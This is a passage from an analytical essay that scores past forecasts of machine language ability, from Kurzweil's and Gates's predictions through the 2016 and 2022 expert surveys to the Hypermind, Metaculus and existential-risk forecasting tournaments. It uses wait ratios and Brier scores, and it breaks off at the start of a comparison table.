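Stuart Armstrong, who had analysed the database of 95 dates for human-level AI, organised two checks. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), he divided the 2009 forecasts into 172 statements, which nine volunteers rated on a five-point scale from true to false. Statements that had come true by 2011 still counted. Of the ratings, 42% were true or weakly true and 46% were false or weakly false. A separate group, recruited through a volunteering website, gave 30% of its ratings on the true side and 57% on the false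 side.

In reviews of his own forecasts, Kurzweil counted 102 out of 108 (94%) and 127 out of 147 (86%) as correct. He added that even the forecasts he counted as wrong "were not all wrong". Part of the gap may come from how each side divided the text into forecasts. For example, Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One assessor split this in two, marking the part about long-distance roads false and the part about local roads true, so Kurzweil got credit for half of a failed forecast.

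The forecasts for 2019 did much worse. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that 34 volunteers assessed 105 statements. They rated about 12% true, 12% weakly true, 15% weakly false and at least half false, and could not decide about the rest. Under the instructions in *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* (2020), they were to judge the world as it was in 2019 and ignore the effects of Covid. This rule was sensible because the pandemic suddenly made remote meetings and classes normal for reasons that had little to do with technological progress.

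Neither assessment gave a separate result for language, so the scorer has to pick out the language items and use the outcome dates for each ability. Here, "the early 2000s" means 2000 to 2005.

| Forecast | Made in | Date named | Outcome | Wait ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephones translate between callers | 1990 | Early 2000s | 2011–2015 | 1.4–2.5 |
| Translating telephones are in common use | 1999 | 2009 | 2011–2015 at the earliest | 1.2–1.6 or more |
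| People dictate most text | 1999 | 2009 | Not yet | More than 2.7 |
| People use computers mostly by speech and gesture | 1999 | 2019 | Not yet, if speech must be common | More than 1.3 |
| People report machines passing the Turing test, but experts reject the tests | 1999 | 2019 | 2014 | 0.75 |
| A machine passes the Turing test | 1999 | 2029 | 2025 for five minutes; open for longer tests | 0.87 for five minutes |

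Kurzweil was fairly accurate about what machines would be able to do, but much less accurate about how people would use them. Continuous dictation was already on sale when he wrote in 1999, and it became very good, but most people went on typing, probably in part because dictating is awkward in an open-plan office. The share of text that people dictate depends on their habits as well as on word error rates, so a failed forecast of that share is weak evidence about the pace of the technology.

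Some of the wording is also vague. If swiping a phone screen is a gesture, then by 2019 people did use computers largely by gesture, and Kurzweil could claim to be half right. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* complained that many of his predictions had so many loopholes that they were nearly impossible to disprove. That complaint fits the gesture prediction better than the dictation prediction, which was clearly false.

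In 2020 a reader commenting on *Assessing Kurzweil* observed that Kurzweil's forecasts about software had done better than those about hardware and biology. This is awkward for Kurzweil because he based his dates on hardware. He expected an affordable computer in 2019 to perform 20 million billion calculations per second. According to *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019), even an Apple computer that cost more than $10,000 was about 1,000 times too slow. Graphics processors, which researchers use to train language models, were much faster than that machine but still too slow to meet the forecast.

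Kurzweil also expected conversational machines to come from studying the brain, but the people who built language models used text instead of brain scans. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* summarises his argument that the resolution of brain scans was doubling every year, that models of the brain would follow, and that machines would match human intelligence by the end of the 2020s. Kurzweil defended the part of his argument that has held up in an interview in TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 851 transcript*, saying that without exponential gains in computation "we wouldn't have large language models". He is right, but nobody in 1999 could have worked out from those gains alone how to build such models.

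### Gates and Lenat

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, repeatedly made the same sort of mistake that Kurzweil made about dictation. In 1997 he said that within ten years speech recognition would be good enough to become a standard part of how people use computers. If Siri's arrival on Apple's phones in 2011 counts as fulfilling that prediction, the wait ratio is 1.4. In 2008 he forecast that within five years people would do more internet searches by speaking than by typing. They still mostly typed in 2026, so the ratio is more than 3.6.

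In 2023 Gates predicted that within five years people would tell their devices what they wanted in everyday language, without having to choose an app. That forecast runs until 2028. He said he had been thinking about such software for nearly 30 years, but that advances in AI had only recently made it practical. This explains why the software took so long, but not why he was confident in 1997 and 2008 that it would come soon.

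Douglas Lenat made his forecast as part of Cyc, a project he began in 1984 to write down common sense as a huge set of logical statements, such as that people who die stay dead. This was the encyclopedia that Bar-Hillel had thought nobody could write. Lenat planned for staff to enter knowledge by hand for about a decade, until the program had enough to learn mostly by reading. In the mid-1990s staff were still supplying most of Cyc's knowledge, so the plan had missed its own target, even though the project still had money.

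The machines that eventually acquired a great deal of common sense by reading were language models. If this happened between 2019, when they solved the Winograd schemas, and 2023, when GPT-4 appeared, the wait ratio for a target of 1995 is 3.2 to 3.5. In 2023, the year he died, Lenat defended his approach in a paper with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. They argued that language models are unreliable reasoners and that a system like Cyc can show every step behind an answer. That may be a good reason to want such a system, but it doesn't make the forecast of when one would be able to read more accurate.

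### The bet on 2029

In *Bet 1* (2002), Mitchell Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, bet Kurzweil that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, the date Kurzweil had predicted. The $20,000 stake goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

Kapor argued that people have bodies and emotions and learn much of what they know from experience, which a machine could not get by reading. He could imagine a machine getting a perfect score on a college entrance exam or winning at *Jeopardy!*, since he thought such feats relied on recalling facts, but he doubted that a machine could put things together in new ways as people do. Kurzweil answered that researchers would work out how the brain does this and copy the method.

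The rules, set out in *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), are far more demanding than a five-minute chat. Three judges each interview one computer and three people by text message, for two hours per candidate, so the computer has to keep up the act for six hours in all. None of the candidates has to tell the truth. Each judge then says whether each candidate is human or a machine, and ranks the four from least to most human. To pass, the computer must do both of these things:

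- convince at least two of the three judges that it is human;
- get a median rank at least as high as those of two of the three people.

Even a perfect imitation could easily fail. If the judges couldn't tell the computer from the people, they would rank the four candidates at random. Working through the possible rankings shows that the computer would then meet the ranking condition 56% of the time. It would also have to convince two judges, so its chance of passing one trial would be at most 56%.

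A session consists of at least three trials, but the published rules don't say how many the computer has to pass. If it has a 50% chance of passing each trial, it will pass at least one of three 88% of the time and all three 13% of the time. A committee with one member from each side and one neutral member will write the detailed rules, and the number of passes it requires could decide the bet.

The bet was still open in late 2026, with a final session due in 2029. Either side may arrange an earlier session if it raises the money. Kapor has already lost the argument on five-minute conversations, but not on two-hour interviews. The tougher test by Rahimov and colleagues, which a standard language model failed, suggests that the extra time may matter a lot. Forecasters on the site Metaculus collectively gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning, according to an October 2025 copy of Barnett's question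 *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020).

Kurzweil deserves some credit for how he has handled the bet. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he rejected Goostman's result, posted a transcript of a conversation with it, and said he expected a long period of dubious claims. He also still stood by his date of 2029 in September 2026, according to itmania.hu's Hungarian news report *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*.

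### Dreyfus and Hofstadter

Kapor gave a date, but most sceptics have made claims about what a particular method cannot do. Such a claim can be right and still mislead people about dates, because someone may find another method.

In *Alchemy and AI*, written for RAND in 1965, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that people use context to understand ambiguous language without following explicit rules, and that rule-based programs could not do the same. He also noticed a pattern in the field of early success and grand claims, followed by unexpected difficulties and disappointment. He suggested that computers might be near their limits, and that researchers would eventually have to consider non-digital machines.

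Dreyfus was right about rule-based programs, which never translated or conversed at amateur level, and the optimism of 1965 faded as he expected. Anyone deciding in 1965 whether to expect a conversational machine within 20 years would have done well to listen to him, even though he had no background in computing. Daniel Crevier later wrote that time had proved some of Dreyfus's comments accurate and perceptive.

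Dreyfus was wrong about digital computers, on which every language model runs. A neural network learns to use context during training, so its programmers do not have to write the rules that he said nobody could write. Language models solved the Winograd schemas, which depend on this sort of context, 54 years after his paper.

Dreyfus later said he had never claimed that AI was impossible and was criticising the attempt to build it from symbols and rules. His defence is accurate for most of the paper, but not for the conclusion, where he gave up on digital machines in general. He named no date, so his prediction has no wait ratio.

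Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, based his doubts on examples. In 2018 he gave Google Translate a passage about a couple who have his and hers versions of everything, including cars. French possessives agree with the thing owned rather than the owner, so the program produced "sa voiture et sa voiture", which doesn't show whose car is whose. A translator who understood the passage would have added words to make that clear. In 2022 Hofstadter reported asking GPT-3 when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time and getting the answer "October 2016".

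Hofstadter's examples were good tests of the systems he used, but they show only that those systems lacked an ability. Newer language models can handle both examples. A scorer should record his claims as true statements about the systems of 2018 and 2022, not as failed forecasts, unless he also said the method could never do better.

In 2023 he said in an interview that his beliefs about AI were collapsing. He had always thought machines could match human intelligence in principle, but had believed this was too far off to worry about. Now he found the speed of progress terrifying. "Far off" is hard to score without a date, but he plainly thought he had been wrong. His change of mind is evidence of how surprising the progress was to a well-informed sceptic, but not that the machines understand. In the same year he was still criticising GPT-4 for its poor imitation of his writing.

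### Marcus and LeCun

Marcus has criticised language models more persistently than almost anyone. In 2020 he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published a list of GPT-3's mistakes. In one, the prompt described someone mixing a little grape juice into cranberry juice and drinking it, and GPT-3 continued the story by saying that the person was now dead. They concluded that GPT-3 had no idea what it was talking about. Later models get most such examples right, which counts against treating the list as evidence of a limit on the method.

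Marcus answers that his main complaint was about reliability, and that fixing particular mistakes doesn't fix their cause. His forecasts support him on this. In December 2022, he predicted that GPT-4, which came out about three months later, would still make things up and make foolish errors, and it did.

Marcus also made a forecast about ten hard tasks for AI that he had agreed on with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. The tasks included understanding a new novel well enough to answer questions about it and writing 10,000 lines of code without bugs. Marcus predicted that no single system would solve more than four by the end of 2025, and said he wouldn't be shocked if none were solved reliably. jessicata, who publishes a yearly review of AI predictions, judged him correct. A commenter thought that one of the newest models could probably do both the reading and coding tasks,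 which would still be within Marcus's limit of four.

This success is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the list included tasks as hard as making discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, and a year is a short time. Jessicata's own forecast shows that sceptics can be wrong even over short periods. In 2023 she chose a word puzzle that asked for a sequence of 20 words with certain repetitions, and predicted that in 2025 models might solve it but would probably fail at something similar that people find easy. She marked herself wrong and wrote that she had underestimated progress. She also warned that her collection leans towards optimists, because people who expect little to happen seldom make predictions.

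In January 2022 Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table. He argued that everyone knows this but no text explains it. Within about a year, ordinary users could ask a language model what would happen to the object and get the right answer, so the prediction counts as a clear failure under the rule for "never".

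LeCun argues in his defence that a company can train a model on any example that critics make famous, and that text still leaves out most of what a child learns from watching the world. That is a reasonable point about what one example proves, but he chose the example to show that the information was not in any text, and models trained on text seem to have learned it.

He also has a mathematical argument against the method. A language model writes one token, or piece of a word, at a time. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, and the model can never recover, then the probability that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is

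(1 − *e*)ⁿ.

If each token had a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, a 1,000-token answer would be correct only 37% of the time, and a 10,000-token answer almost never. LeCun concluded that longer answers were bound to go wrong.

The formula is right if errors are independent and permanent. Newer models often write out their reasoning and correct mistakes along the way, so many of their errors are not permanent. A model that makes more mistakes but corrects them can do better on a long task than one that makes fewer and never corrects them. The problem was therefore real for the models of early 2023, but the argument is no reason to expect it to last.

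In January 2025 LeCun predicted that within five years nobody in their right mind would use language models of the current kind as the central component of an AI system. Nearly two years later they were still the central component of the leading systems, but the forecast period runs until January 2030. Scoring the forecast will require deciding how much a model has to change before it is no longer "of the current kind".

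## Scoring expert surveys and forecasting tournaments since 2016

In May and June 2016, a few months before Google moved its translation service to neural networks, Grace and colleagues emailed a survey to the 1,634 people who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences the year before. The emails offered payment but did not mention the survey's topic, so that people with strong opinions on AI would not be more likely to reply. The 352 people who replied (21%) resembled a sample of those who did not, except that they had fewer citations.

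The survey listed 32 milestones, 11 of them about human language. Some set a fairly exact standard. A machine had to match a typical person at transcribing speech with varied accents in a noisy place, answer "easily Googleable" factual questions better than an expert with internet access, or write a history essay that would earn high grades in high school and get past plagiarism detectors. Others were much harder, such as writing a story good enough for the *New York Times* bestseller list, or translating a newly discovered language from a single document that also existed in English.

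Each person saw only a few milestones, so between 27 and 47 people answered each language item. As with the translation milestone, one group named years and the other gave probabilities, so a median from one group may be based on only 15 or 20 people.

The two groups often gave different answers when they should have agreed. The first group's median date for a 50% chance that AI could compose a song good enough for the American top 40 was ten years away, while the second group's median chance within ten years was 27.5%. Levermore compared the answers on ten milestones and found that asking for probabilities produced later forecasts on five, earlier ones on two, and no difference on three.

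### Levermore's scores

Levermore judged that machines had reached 10 of the 32 milestones by February 2023, and was 90% confident that the true number was between 7 and 15. He estimated that the researchers had expected about nine, and gave their forecasts a Brier score of 0.21. He also scored altered versions of their forecasts to see whether different ones would have done better.

| Forecasts | Brier score |
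|---|---|
| As the researchers gave them | 0.21 |
| Every date 1.2 times later | 0.25 |
| Every date 1.5 times later | 0.26 |
| Every date 1.2 times sooner | 0.24 |
| Every date 1.5 times sooner | 0.29 |
| Dates shuffled among the milestones | 0.31 |
| 50% for everything | 0.25 |

He concluded that the researchers were fairly accurate about both the overall pace and which areas would move fastest. The first conclusion is better supported than the second. The score of 0.31 comes from a single, unlucky random shuffle, while the average over all possible shuffles is 0.27.

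A tougher comparison is with someone who gives every milestone the same probability. If we draw straight lines between the researchers' answers, as in the earlier translation example, they expected machines to reach 9.2 of the 32 milestones by the date Levermore used, and their score is 0.22. Someone who gave each milestone a 29% chance would have expected about the same number and also scored 0.22. The researchers were right about how many milestones machines would reach, but giving different milestones different probabilities did not improve their score.

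The surveyed experts overestimated progress in games and robotics and underestimated progress in language. On the same straight-line reading, they expected machines to reach about four of the 10 milestones in games and robotics, but machines reached one, winning at poker. They expected machines to reach between two and three of the 11 language milestones, and Levermore counted four.

#### Disputed verdicts

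The high-school essay was one of the hardest milestones to judge. ChatGPT had been out for about two months, and Levermore could find no report of an essay written entirely by it that had earned high marks. One teacher had given two of its history essays 9 out of 20 or less. Levermore therefore marked the milestone as not reached. He soon accepted that Microsoft's Bing chatbot could write a good enough essay, but kept his verdict because the chatbot came out after his cut-off. Yet the survey's question was whether a leading laboratory could do the task within a year if it chose to, and a laboratory had clearly built the system before the public could use it.

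Counting the essay would have worsened the researchers' score from 0.21 to 0.24, even though their median date for it, 2023, was almost exactly right. This is because the scorer rounded their probabilities down, so a milestone with an estimated chance of 38% went into the calculation at 10%.

He judged that machines could transcribe as well as a typical person, relying mainly on tests of OpenAI's Whisper. Those tests provided less evidence about noise and accents, which the milestone explicitly included, and a reader who tried Whisper on a difficult recording thought it did worse than a person would. On translation, he asked three bilingual friends, who all thought they still translated better than the machine. This is weak evidence because people may overrate their own translations.

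The verdict on explaining moves in computer games was more doubtful. Levermore changed it from false to true after ChatGPT explained its moves in Scrabble and described what another program might be doing in an Atari game. But the Atari account was hypothetical, so it could not show that a machine can explain the real reasons for its moves.

Judges also disagreed when the evidence was a published result. Zhang and colleagues, but not Levermore, counted the milestone of beating professional testers at all Atari games as reached in March 2020, when a system from Google's DeepMind laboratory passed the human benchmark. Because there are only 32 milestones, a few such decisions can change the score noticeably.

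### The language milestones after ten years

The survey's ten-year forecasts came due in mid-2026. Most of the second group's probabilities are not available for individual items, so the table below applies the straight-line method to the first group's dates. The wait ratios use the median date for a 50% chance.

| Milestone | Years to a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Chance within 10 years | Outcome by mid-2026 | Brier score | Wait ratio |
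|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translate like a fluent amateur | 3, 7, 15 | 65% | Met, 2018–2024 | 0.12 | 0.3–1.1 |
| Transcribe accents and noise like a typical person | 5, 10, 20 | 50% | Met, about 2022 | 0.25 | 0.6 |
| Answer simple factual questions better than an expert | 3, 5, 10 | 90% | Met, about 2022 | 0.01 | 1.2 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 5, 10, 15 | 50% | Met, about 2022 | 0.25 | 0.6 |
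| Give good answers where none is definite | 4, 10, 17.5 | 50% | Met, about 2022 | 0.25 | 0.6 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2, 7, 15 | 65% | Met, 2023 | 0.12 | 1.0 |
| Read aloud like a voice actor | 5, 10, 15 | 50% | Open | 0.25 | Open |
| Learn to translate speech from subtitled films | 5, 10, 15 | 50% | Open | 0.25 | Open |
| Handle telephone banking like a human operator | 3, 6, 10 | 90% | Not shown | 0.81 | More than 1.7 |
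| Write a bestseller | 10, 30, 50 | 10% | Not shown | 0.01 | More than 0.3 |
| Translate a newly discovered language from one document | 10, 20, 50 | 10% | Not shown | 0.01 | More than 0.5 |
| **Average** | | | | **0.21** | |

The two open verdicts don't affect the average, since both forecasts were 50%. The verdict on telephone banking affects it a lot. In *τ-Voice*, the closest evidence, voice systems from early 2026 completed at most about half of their customer-service calls, even with clean audio. But none of those calls was to a bank, and a laboratory might have been able to build a good enough system with a year's effort. If so, the item scores 0.01 and the average falls to 0.14. If a machine could already have written a bestseller, the average would rise by 0.07.

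The researchers' probabilities add up to an expected 5.8 milestones, and machines clearly reached six. Machines reached both milestones given a 65% chance, at least three of the five given a 50% chance, and apparently neither of the two given a 10% chance. As a group, the ten-year forecasts were about right, or slightly underestimated progress if the unresolved milestones have also been reached. The forecasts underestimated progress on harder questions and transcription, and probably overestimated it on telephone banking.

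This result depends on how the question was asked. The second group gave translation a 50% chance within ten years, which scores 0.25 instead of 0.12. It also gave later forecasts for transcription, so its score there would be worse too. The six successes are correlated, so they count as fewer than six independent tests.

A stricter scorer could also date the question-answering milestones to 2024. At launch, ChatGPT couldn't search the web and often gave made-up answers, so it probably didn't beat an expert who could look up the answer. The wait ratio would then be 1.6 for simple questions and 0.8 for the two harder kinds, and the Brier scores would stay the same.

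### The 2022 survey and Alexander's objection

In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the essayist Scott Alexander was at first astonished by how well the researchers surveyed in 2016 had done. By his count, six milestones had come earlier than their median dates and six later. Only one milestone had missed the date by which they were 90% sure it would happen, a machine beating the best human players at the video game *Angry Birds*.

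Then he looked at the survey that Grace's team repeated in the summer of 2022, with the same wording and similarly qualified people. About 740 researchers answered, 45 of whom had also answered in 2016. The next table gives his figures for six language milestones.

| Milestone | Median date in 2016 | Median date in 2022 | Met, according to Alexander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate like a fluent amateur | 2023 | 2027 | Not yet |
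| Transcribe speech | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Answer simple factual questions | 2021 | 2026–2027 | 2022 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Give good answers where none is definite | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |

He counted nine milestones that arrived before the dates researchers gave in 2022 and none that arrived on time or late. The researchers had thought eight of them had less than a 10% chance of arriving so early. Some had already happened by then. A program had beaten leading professionals at poker in 2019, for instance, but the median answer in 2022 was that this would take until 2027.

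People may have assumed that nobody would ask about something already done, and so read the poker question as asking for more than it did. Alexander therefore looked at the five milestones that, in his view, ChatGPT first reached about three months after the survey closed. These were not trick questions, but the researchers expected to wait between four and ten years. Even the stricter date of 2024 for answering questions gives wait ratios of 0.2 to 0.4, so the researchers expected much too long a wait either way.

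Alexander suspects that people answer such questions by picking a length of time that sounds reasonable. They might say "about six years" for something that seems hard but not impossible, no matter what year they are asked. If the event happened in 2023, someone who gave that answer in 2016 would look wise and someone who gave it in 2022 would look foolish, although both used the same method.

If everyone had worked this way, the predicted dates would have moved six years later between the surveys. If the researchers had held firm views about dates and learned nothing new, the dates would not have moved at all. The median shift was three years for the full list and two years for the 11 language milestones. Some dates moved earlier, including the one for the bestseller, which went from 2046 to 2032. The researchers evidently paid some attention to progress, but not nearly enough.

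The 2022 answers can't prove that the 2016 respondents were guessing, since most of the 2022 respondents were different people. A forecaster can also be right about six ordinary years and wrong about the sudden change that follows. But Alexander's explanation fits the finding that the 2016 researchers did no better than someone who gave every milestone the same probability. He found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which the 2022 researchers expected the milestones and the order in which they arrived. The predicted date for the essay milestone is also less impressive than he suggests. It was 2023 when respondents were asked to name years, but Grace and colleagues combined both ways of asking and published an estimate of 2026.

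The success of the 2016 predictions is therefore modest evidence of skill. The evidence would be stronger if a second group had also done well on the same questions.

#### The surveys of 2019 and 2023

In late 2019 and early 2020, Zhang and colleagues surveyed authors from the same two conferences and used forecasts from 296 of them. They asked when a milestone would be "achieved and made public", which is easier to check than whether a laboratory could have done it. They also made the essay task harder by asking for ten pages that would get high grades in a college history class.

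Zhang and colleagues' respondents expected 13 of 18 repeated milestones sooner than respondents had in 2016, even though public achievement of a milestone generally comes later than the ability to achieve it. Among the language milestones, the date for writing a bestseller changed most. It moved to 2034, from 2059 when Zhang and colleagues recalculated the 2016 forecast by their own method, or from 2049 as originally published. They suggest that the Transformer may explain the change. If so, some researchers had noticed three years before ChatGPT that progress in language was speeding up.

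By January 2022, Zhang and colleagues could confirm only two of the 2016 milestones as met, in poker and Atari games. They thought machines might already be able to write the high-school essay, answer simple factual questions and read aloud convincingly, but they knew of nobody who had tested the latest models on those tasks.

Another large survey followed in late 2023. It came after both ChatGPT and GPT-4, so it can't show whether researchers saw them coming.

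### Forecasting a test score

Tournaments avoid many of these disputes by asking forecasters to predict a score on a benchmark. The benchmark most relevant to language is MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects from high school to professional level. According to Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, MMLU's creators wanted a harder test than those on which models had already outperformed people. When MMLU appeared in September 2020, most models scored about 25%, the same as guessing, and GPT-3 scored 44%. An expert in every subject would score about 90%.

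#### The Hypermind forecasts

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks in June of each of the next four years. The forecasters came from Hypermind, a company that pays people for accurate predictions, and each question carried $5,000 in prizes. *AI Forecasting One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022) reported the first results. The forecasters had expected the best MMLU score to rise 13 percentage points to 57.1% by June 2022, but it rose 24 points to 68%. The forecasters had also been confident, so the actual score was far out in the tail of their distribution.

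The forecasters did even worse on a test of competition mathematics, where they expected the best model to score 12.7% and it scored 50.3%. Researchers published that result on the day the forecasts came due, so a cut-off one day earlier would have made the forecasters look much better. They also underestimated progress on recognising actions in videos but overestimated it on classifying images altered to fool the machine, so their errors did not come from a general belief that AI would progress slowly.

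The website limited how wide a distribution people could enter, which may partly explain the forecasters' error on MMLU. One participant, Eli Lifland, thought there was perhaps a 40% chance that, without the limit, the true score would have fallen inside his 90% range. Removing the limit would have let the forecasters express less confidence, but their central estimate would still have been much too low.

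Steinhardt had thought the mathematics forecasts were too bold, so he would have done worse, and he suspected that most of his colleagues would have done worse still. He therefore published his own forecasts in July 2022 for the following June, and his *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) compares them with others. GPT-4 set the new MMLU record of 86.4%. Steinhardt had given a 34% chance to a higher score, so he had underestimated progress somewhat but was not badly wrong. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, did about as well. Hypermind's median forecast in July had been 72.5%, and the true score again fell far outside the range its forecasters thought likely, even though they had a month longer than Steinhardt and could read his reasons.

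Steinhardt expected better prompting to contribute to the MMLU gain, but the record score came from GPT-4 with five worked examples and no special prompting method. He was right that most of the gain would come from larger models, so his success doesn't look like pure luck, although he points out that it is based on only two forecasts.

One reader commented that he had declined to forecast MMLU because he had known GPT-4's score many months before the public did. So at least some of the outside forecasters' error came from not knowing what a laboratory had already built, rather than from misjudging how fast AI can improve.

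#### The Metaculus tournament

Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, examined a broader tournament, using 69 questions on AI with known answers, out of 111 that Open Philanthropy had commissioned. The forecasters underestimated scores on benchmarks, overestimated computing power and the number of papers that researchers would publish, and slightly overestimated economic measures. These opposite errors cancelled out, so overall the crowd was no more likely to predict progress that was too slow than too fast.

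Prieto doubts that these questions can show that AI was improving at tests faster than it was affecting the world. The ranking of supercomputers that he used for computing power mostly covers machines for scientific simulations, and the number of new papers over six months depends partly on conference deadlines. The benchmark result is the relevant one for language, and scores on tests of text were also among the biggest surprises.

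About 70% of the crowd's forecasts were better than spreading the probability evenly over the permitted range, which is a very low standard. The crowd's average score was 0.70, where an even spread scores 0, compared with 2.17 for all questions of this type on the site. The AI questions may have been harder. Forecasts about two years ahead were no less accurate than those for less than a year, and questions with more forecasters did not get better answers.

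Alexander cites a similar comparison for yes-or-no questions. Metaculus beat a simple statistical rule by 0.88 points on 56 AI questions and by 1.25 points on all 1,373. Its AI forecasts were informative, but less so than its forecasts on other topics.

#### The persuasion tournament

The largest comparison of specialists with skilled generalists is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part over the four months to the end of October 2022. Some were experts on AI, pandemics, nuclear weapons or climate change. The others were superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records on many kinds of question. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

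The Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the 172 questions by mid-2025. Two of those 38 were about language benchmarks, MMLU and QuALITY. QuALITY consists of multiple-choice questions about texts several thousand words long. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the results.

| Test | AI experts | Superforecasters |
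|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| MATH, competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

For the benchmarks, these are presumably the probabilities that each group gave to a score at least as high as the one reached. Calculating a Brier score from them would be unfair because the threshold was set by the result, not chosen in advance. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would give such results a 50% chance on average. By that standard, the experts were about right on QuALITY but somewhat underestimated progress on MMLU. The superforecasters underestimated progress on QuALITY and greatly underestimated it on MMLU.

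The experts may have had better information as well as better judgment. Shortly before many participants made their first forecasts, a Google model had raised the best score on MATH from 7% to 50%. Steinhardt found that the superforecasters' first forecasts for 2024 gave only a 5% chance of a score above 55%. They later raised their estimates, so the discussion helped, but their final estimates were still lower than the experts'.

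Good forecasters can learn to predict no change, a habit that fails when technology changes quickly. Sempere observes in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* that such predictions "might do well, until it doesn't". If a disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year, it could take decades to happen, and until then someone who always says 0% will have a better record than someone who always says 2%. Superforecasters earned their reputations mainly on short-term questions about politics and economics, where things usually stay the same.

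Over the tournament's 38 questions as a whole, however, the experts were only about as accurate as the other group, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Both groups overestimated green technology. The typical individual in either group also failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and continuing the existing trend. Predicting no change would have been very inaccurate for MMLU, but it worked well for the many other questions about rare events that didn't happen.

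Taking the median of everyone's forecasts greatly improved accuracy, but not enough to clearly beat the trend. For language tests, the median could not have solved the main problem, because most people were wrong in the same direction.

### The forecasts for 2025

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest collected forecasts of the next year's AI progress from 421 people. Epoch AI describes them as mostly early in their careers and inclined to expect very rapid progress. Half expected machines to be better and cheaper than people at every task by 2030. If earlier forecasters had underestimated progress because they were too sceptical of AI, this group should have done better.

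The five benchmarks in the survey covered machine-learning research, programming, cybersecurity, using a computer, and very hard mathematics. None is mainly a test of language, but language models took them all and had to understand written instructions to do so. The last column of the table shows the actual gain divided by the gain the median forecaster expected, so a number above 1 means progress was faster than forecast.

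| Benchmark | Best score at the start of 2025 | Median forecast for the end of the year | Actual score | Actual gain divided by forecast gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified, programming | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.6 |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
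| FrontierMath, mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |

The forecasts were about right on research and mathematics, too low on cybersecurity and computer use, and too high on programming. Many people thought companies would avoid publishing high cybersecurity scores, because a model that did well might look dangerous. Some argued that companies were working hard to raise the programming score, which was true, but it rose less than they expected. AI Futures Project also overestimated programming in its own scenario, predicting a benchmark score of 85% by mid-2025, when the best score was 74.5%.

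Three other survey questions were about whether OpenAI would raise its official danger ratings for its models. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings went up, so the median forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than always saying 50%. A fourth question, about persuasion, is void because OpenAI dropped the category.

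The forecasters, who were AI enthusiasts, were less accurate about AI revenue and public concern. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure in the survey, but Epoch AI estimates that with a corrected figure, forecasters who expected revenue to triple would still have predicted only about $19 billion. The group also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

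Forecasts for the end of 2026 cannot be scored yet, but several were soon out of date. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), the blogger writes that by early March her January forecast for the length of software tasks that models can complete already looked clearly too conservative. In April and May, a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public forecast a stricter version of the same measure, the length of task that the best model completes 80% of the time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that all three groups' medians for the end of the year were between three and four hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the evaluator METR measured a model at three hours and six minutes.

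## Comparing accurate and inaccurate forecasts

The forecasts scored so far cover 75 years, and a few of them came close. The table below puts them side by side to see what the close ones had in common. It uses one reading of each forecast, the one nearest to the forecaster's own words, and leaves out forecasts that nearly repeat another row, are too vague for a single reading, or remain open. The last column shows which of these features each forecast has:

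- M: it names a number or pass mark that an outsider could check.
- G: a group made it.
- S: the forecaster stood to gain funding, sales or publicity from it.
- E: the forecaster had worked on the ability or on closely related computing.
- T: it relied mainly on trends in computing power or test scores.

The last eight rows are denials, and their "date named" is the period that the denial covered.

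| Forecaster and year | Ability | Date named | Outcome date | Wait ratio or verdict | Features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | Five-minute imitation game | 2000 | 2014–2025 | 1.3–1.5 | M, E |
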